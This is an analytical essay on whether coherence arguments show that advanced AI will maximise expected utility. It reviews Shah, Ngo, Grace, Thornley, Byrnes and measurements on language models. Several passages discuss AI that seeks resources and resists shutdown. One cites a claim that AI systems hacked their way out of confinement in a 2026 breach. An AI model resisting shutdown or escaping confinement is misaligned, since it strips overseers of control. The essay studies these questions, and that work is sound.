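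The restriction also leaves out some recognisable agents. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to always act honourably. Bob clearly has a long-term goal, but he might refuse to tell a lie that would clear his debt sooner, and preferences about his final bank balance can't explain that refusal.

### Putting the history into the state

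The two-state result disappears if each state includes a record of where the agent has been. An agent that starts in A and makes two decisions can then finish in one of four states, written AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB. An agent that always moves picks ABA over ABB. If it had somehow stayed in A at the first step, it would have picked AAB over AAA. No final state appears in both comparisons, so we can give ABA and AAB a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0, which makes the policy of always moving optimal.

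The same method works for every policy because only one route leads to each record. Byrnes noted that the theorem is trivial whenever the agent always starts in the same place and routes never rejoin after they split.

He thinks the real world is different, because different routes do lead to the same state, as far as anyone can measure. An agent that cares about what a ledger of history will contain in 2050 could do anything it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent has preferences over trajectories, and that the ledger is just a way of building them in.

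In principle, reversible physics would let us rewrite a preference for never using one's little finger as an extremely long condition on the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes regards this as an irrelevant technicality, and no real agent could observe the world in that much detail. His answer is reasonable, but it ignores differences that nobody can detect, so it relies on the same kind of merging that Dai proposed.

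### Degrees of coherence

Dylan Xu, Ngo and Martín Soto took a different approach in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024). Instead of sorting policies into coherent and incoherent, they ask how much more likely a policy is to come from pursuing a random goal than from choosing actions at random. They compare two ways of producing a policy $\pi$. One draws it uniformly from all possible policies. The other draws a reward function at random, then picks a policy that is optimal for it. The coherence of $\pi$ is

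$$C(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}=\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that $\pi$ came from a random reward, if a fair coin decided which method to use. A policy with $p=0.8$ has a coherence of 4, and one with $p=0.5$ has a coherence of 1. In a model with ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state, or just over a million. A coherence of 4 therefore means that the random-reward method produces this policy about four times in a million.

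The researchers estimated $p$ by training classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. They generated 10,000 random Markov decision processes of this size, with deterministic transitions and an option to stay put in every state. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward one step later counted for 90% as much. They solved half of the processes to get optimal policies and gave the other half random ones. Rewards were often sparse because the researchers assigned them only to a random number of transitions.

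The most useful clue was the number of states in which the policy stayed put. The next best was how many onward moves were available in the states the policy visited, followed by how long it took to enter a loop. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. The classifiers couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition.

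If every transition can have its own reward, no policy scores zero. Shah's method can construct rewards that favour any given policy, and small changes to those rewards won't make another policy better, so a random draw always has some chance of producing rewards that favour it. Policies can score zero if rewards are very sparse. The score therefore depends on which reward functions we consider likely, and the researchers say that their uniform distributions are somewhat "hacky". A different discount factor could also change the results. They also say that reaching high-reward parts of a small model may not be the same as changing the world in a dangerous way. In most environments, they add, the method still takes too much computation to apply to real AI systems.

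A commenter suggested allowing rewards only for distant goals, as in Wentworth's theorem. One of the researchers agreed, and proposed marking off a part of the model that contains no rewards and measuring how consistently the policy behaves inside it.

### Agents that fail to anticipate their own choices

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, assume we already know the goal. They study models that learn how agents usually act and then generate actions one at a time, choosing each according to what a successful agent would probably have done. The problem is that the model chooses each action as if its later actions will be ordinary ones, when it will choose those for success too.

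Their example is a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path then forks. One fork on the ridge leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. Both forks in the forest give a 75% chance of success. A runner who picks forks at random succeeds half the time on the ridge, so a model that imitates successful runners takes the ridge only 40% of the time:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.75}=0.4.$$

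But this model would never choose the chasm, because no successful runner went that way. The ridge is therefore completely safe for this model, but its first choice doesn't take that into account.

Karwowski and Douglas define a policy's incoherence by comparing it with a second policy, $\pi^\delta$, which makes better use of the first policy's likely future choices:

$$\kappa_\delta(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi^\delta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),\qquad \pi^\delta(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^\pi(s,a)/\delta}.$$

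Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the race, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the logarithm of the chance of success if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The number $\delta$ controls how strongly the second policy favours the best action. With $\delta=1$, it chooses each action in proportion to its chance of success. These chances are now 1 and 0.75, so it takes the ridge about 57% of the time. The imitating model's incoherence is about 0.06. A policy can be coherent in this sense without getting the best possible result. One that takes the ridge 57% of the time and then avoids the chasm has an incoherence of zero, although it would do better to take the ridge every time.

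Karwowski and Douglas's main result is a proof that repeatedly training a model on its own actions never lowers its expected reward, and that its policy approaches an optimal one if every action had a nonzero probability at the start. In the race, the model takes the ridge 47% of the time after one round of retraining, 54% after two and 90% after nine. Incoherence approaches zero if $\delta$ also shrinks towards zero over the rounds. When actions have predictable effects, this retraining produces the same sequence of policies as making the model favour high rewards increasingly strongly.

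These are mathematical results, and Karwowski and Douglas checked them numerically only in toy environments. Their definition lets some behaviour fail, but only relative to a reward that someone specified in advance. If we could choose the reward after watching the runner, we could reward the forest path, and a runner who always took it would be perfectly coherent.

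## Does the argument bear on whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

Whether Ngo's argument matters for this question depends on why someone expects advanced AI to maximise expected utility. People have used coherence to support three different claims:

- The logical claim: a superintelligent agent must be coherent, and a coherent agent must have goals.
- The modelling claim: if an agent already has goals, we should model it as an expected-utility maximiser.
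- The training claim: training and competition push AI systems towards pursuing outcomes consistently.

Shah attacks only the logical claim. A year after his post, he wrote that the VNM theorem and similar results "simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think", which grants much of the modelling claim. Ngo rejects the logical claim too, and he also doubts the modelling claim because he thinks nobody has explained what maximising expected utility means for a real agent. The training claim is a prediction about how people will build AI, and Ngo argues only that coherence arguments do little to support it, not that it is false.

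### Kosoy's reading of Yudkowsky

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, reviewed Shah's post about a year after it appeared. Kosoy agreed that the VNM theorem doesn't imply goals, but didn't think Yudkowsky had said it did. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky makes the modelling claim that if we assume an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximiser, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it.

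Kosoy still wants to study such agents because they are the main source of AI risk and also the most straightforward protection against it. A system that defends people from dangerous AI would have to make sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world, and Kosoy regards such planning as goal-directed almost by definition.

But Kosoy concedes that the modelling claim has little content without further restrictions, because it allows any behaviour. Kosoy's own preferred theory of learning can technically be rewritten as expected-utility maximisation, but the rewritten version doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. Kosoy concludes that the VNM theorem has the wrong assumptions for studying goal-directed agents, and that researchers should look for better ones. This is fairly close to Ngo's diagnosis, although Ngo would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour.

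Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about whether an AI that plans must have goals. Shah pointed to Google Maps, which plans routes for people but doesn't try to acquire resources. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works inside a model that people gave it, whereas a general intelligence has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would show that resources are useful. That seems right, but a system whose model shows this won't necessarily try to get resources. Kosoy's conclusion also requires the system to choose its plans for their effects on the world.

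### Grace's case for a pressure towards coherence

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, while forecasts about AI are about probability. Even if coherence permits every behaviour, it could still make some behaviours much less likely.

She also argues that an agent has to be coherent given the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't make it coherent by finding a utility function that fits its actions. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose morning classes it can't attend. We could say that the program loves this exact sequence of purchases. But if it just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in each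 comparison, then it is giving away money it wants to keep, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace imagines two couples in parked cars to show that inner conflict can be real without appearing in behaviour. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car moves, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple in it settles the argument.

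Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change: the agent may revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She focuses on self-revision and expects the other two to work similarly.

This pressure would matter for AI risk only if it tended to produce recognisable goals, and Grace thinks it probably would. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of swaps. It would then waste less and push harder in one direction, much as a car gets further when two drivers stop taking turns to steer towards different places. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses, without data on how agents change.

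She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, and be able to change its own preferences. It must also respond to the loss by becoming more coherent. An agent that approved of every trade in a circle of trades that lost it money might instead conclude that losing the money was good. Humans have had a very long time to reform, and most still violate independence in their preferences about the $1 million and $5 million gambles.

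In the discussion under her post, Grace distinguished weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) from strongly having goals (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that coherence arguments could explain a move from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how large the effect would be. He was more doubtful about the step from intelligence to having any goals at all. It wasn't obvious to him that a superintelligent expert system would care about anything, or that the language model GPT-3 did.

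Some of the disagreement was about the word "imply". Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, pointed out that in ordinary speech it can mean "make more likely", and suggested "entail" instead. Shah's post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

### Ngo's reply to Grace

Ngo told Grace that a better argument about probabilities wouldn't meet his main concern. If we define expected-utility maximisation by behaviour alone, it applies to every agent. Grace avoids this by appealing to internal preferences, which she suggests are tendencies to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replied that this again defines them by behaviour. He wrote "I just don't know what it means" about the claim that an agent with weak goals has reason to become an expected-utility maximiser, rather than calling the claim false.

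He compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and we could prove theorems about them in certain games. But nobody could measure the health points of a real person, and a doctor couldn't work out what to do from a theorem that more points are always better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, used the same analogy to argue against Ngo. If someone proved that doctors should sort emergency patients by a single number with these properties, he said, it would be a great advance in medicine, even if "damage" remained undefined. Ngo agreed that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first, and compared this to the use of utility in economics. But he argued that it wouldn't help them design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolism.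 He thinks designing advanced AI is like designing the liver, and requires a theory of concepts, instincts and desires.

This reply is strongest against attempts to derive an AI's inner structure from the theorems, and weaker against Grace's other two routes. A company can notice that its assistant wastes money without a theory of the assistant's preferences, because the company knows that it wants the money itself.

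Grace's post cites Ngo's in a footnote as agreeing with Shah. Much of the later debate addresses Shah directly. More than 100 posts and comments, the latest from May 2026, link to his post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. This makes it hard to trace any separate influence of Ngo's post.

### Thornley's objection to the theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a different argument against the modelling claim in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers often wrote that, according to certain theorems, any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them shows what the researchers claimed.

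Dominated strategies don't appear in the VNM theorem. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, restrict beliefs and not preferences. The complete class theorem does link undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the VNM axioms leads to dominated choices, but they need substantive assumptions about how the agent will choose. A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives such arguments for each VNM axiom, and those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

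Thornley therefore concentrates on completeness. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell the difference by improving one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case you have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

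Someone with this gap can lose money. Suppose you start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You didn't prefer what you gave up in either swap, but you are now a dollar poorer. Your preferences didn't force you to make these trades, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy you would keep the album, because you like the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar you turned down.

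He shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy rules out B, because B is worse than an earlier option A, and leaves only C. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences if it preferred B to C. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned A down.

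Ngo argues that every behaviour passes the test for coherence, while Thornley argues that an agent could fail the test and lose nothing. Both can be right, because Ngo is talking about observed behaviour and Thornley about preferences. No utility function represents the preferences of someone with a preferential gap between the egg and the album. But if that person swaps one for the other, Shah's construction can still provide a utility function over trajectories that makes the swap optimal.

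Shah replied with a small theorem about an agent that would pay a definite amount to move from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves back to its starting world makes it pay a positive total, it can't have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which isn't enough to give the agent a utility function. Shah had also assumed completeness by giving every pair of worlds a price. By the end they agreed on most of the mathematics, but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left out an assumption.

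Another reply is that coherence will tend to emerge in practice, whatever the theorems require. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this way in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). We can picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of two that acts only when both members agree. Suppose one trade would take 1 unit from the first member and give the second 3, and another would do the reverse. The committee would reject either trade on its own. But if the two trades are equally likely to come up, each member gains 1 unit on average by agreeing in advance to accept whichever one does. A committee that makes enough of these deals will act as if it had complete preferences. The gains give an agent a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, but only if the members can foresee the trades and keep to the deal.

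Thornley doesn't deny that standard training might produce expected-utility maximisers for other reasons, or that other kinds of agent could be dangerous. He cares about the error because he thinks incomplete preferences could be useful. An agent with complete preferences will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley thinks developers might train agents to have preferential gaps, so that they let people switch them off. If coherence theorems showed that advanced agents must have complete preferences, there would be little point in trying to train agents this way.

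### The 2026 exchange about training

In 2026, Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post that the objection had missed how his argument works. Shah's construction can excuse an agent that keeps paying to swap fruit in a circle, by giving it a preference for histories that contain circular trades. But reinforcement learning, he argued, scores an AI on later results, so circular strategies would score lower and training would eliminate any preference for such histories. He made a similar point about evolution, which he thinks explains why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. He also cited the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AI systems acting coherently enough to hack their way out of confinement.

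A reply, apparently by Steven Byrnes, divided the argument into two parts. We first need a reason to think that the agent cares how the world turns out later. Only then can we conclude that a highly competent agent will seek resources and resist shutdown. An agent that wanted only to act at random, like Shah's twitching robot, could do so perfectly without being dangerous in this way. Byrnes accepted Yudkowsky's point about reinforcement learning as a valid reason to expect AI to care about outcomes, especially since developers already train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. But he wanted people to state it as a premise.

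This seems to be the right way to divide the argument. Yudkowsky's reply supports the claim about training, and it isn't a new defence, because he had already appealed to optimisation pressure in his writing on Arbital. It also avoids much of Ngo's objection, because the people who train an AI choose a reward before they see its behaviour. But training removes only the circular behaviour that lowers reward. If the grader ignores wasted steps, a model can keep taking them, and a good score in training doesn't determine which goals the model will have in other situations.

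Others in the discussion thought Shah's title was false. One argued that the term "coherence arguments" has always covered a wide class, including Yudkowsky's point about training. Byrnes answered that people normally use the term for the argument that effective agents have consistent preferences, and that a forecast of how developers will train AI is a separate claim.

Byrnes offered a classroom counterexample to the idea that coherence arises automatically. Teenagers trading on a pretend stock market would leave plenty of easy profits for anyone who wants them if they didn't care about ending up with play money and only wanted the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. A critic replied that these students would soon run out of money, after which coherent traders would dominate the market. This reply appeals to competition, Grace's third route. Competition favours coherent traders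 in the classroom because the rules give more influence to whoever has more money, so the reply supports a similar prediction about AI only where resources bring influence in the same way.

Byrnes very strongly expects by default that powerful AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he knows of no proof that it must, and he thinks this leaves an important opening for making AI safe. He had already suggested in *Foom and doom 2* that the same expectation lies behind Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligent AI will behave like a utility maximiser. One reader objected that Byrnes was guessing at the source of Yudkowsky's conclusions and had removed an important subtlety.

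### Measurements on language models

Researchers have also begun to measure coherence in existing AI systems. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so, using a list of several hundred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen so that the formula

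$$P(x\text{ chosen over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

matched the models' answers as closely as possible. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. By coherence, the researchers mean that one set of utilities fits the answers well. They found that larger models fitted better, had fewer circular preferences, and came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes.

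A model can clearly fail this test, because the same outcomes appear in many different pairs. That meets Ngo's objection that real choices never repeat, but only because the researchers decided in advance what the outcomes were. The models also had to pick an option every time. If a model always picks the first one, averaging over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent, even though it may have no view. The results are therefore weak evidence on Thornley's question about completeness. Consistent answers to a questionnaire also don't show that a model would act over a long period to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

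Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) mean something quite different by coherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, the part that stays the same between attempts, and variance, the part that changes. Their measure is

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose mistakes are all random scores 1. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

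This conclusion needs care, because incoherence can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Random mistakes also don't show that a system lacks a goal, since a chess player who blunders unpredictably is still trying to win.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier asked people to judge how coherent various animals, machines and organisations are. A critic argued that his questions mixed at least two notions of coherence. The critic agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. But an organisation can get better at each of its projects without all of them serving one overall goal.

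Models can fail this test too, but only because the researchers chose the correct result beforehand. Ngo's problem was how to recognise incoherence when nobody has told us what the agent wants. *Utility Engineering* comes closer to that problem because it inferred the utilities from the models' own answers, but it covered only outcomes that humans had already picked out and described.
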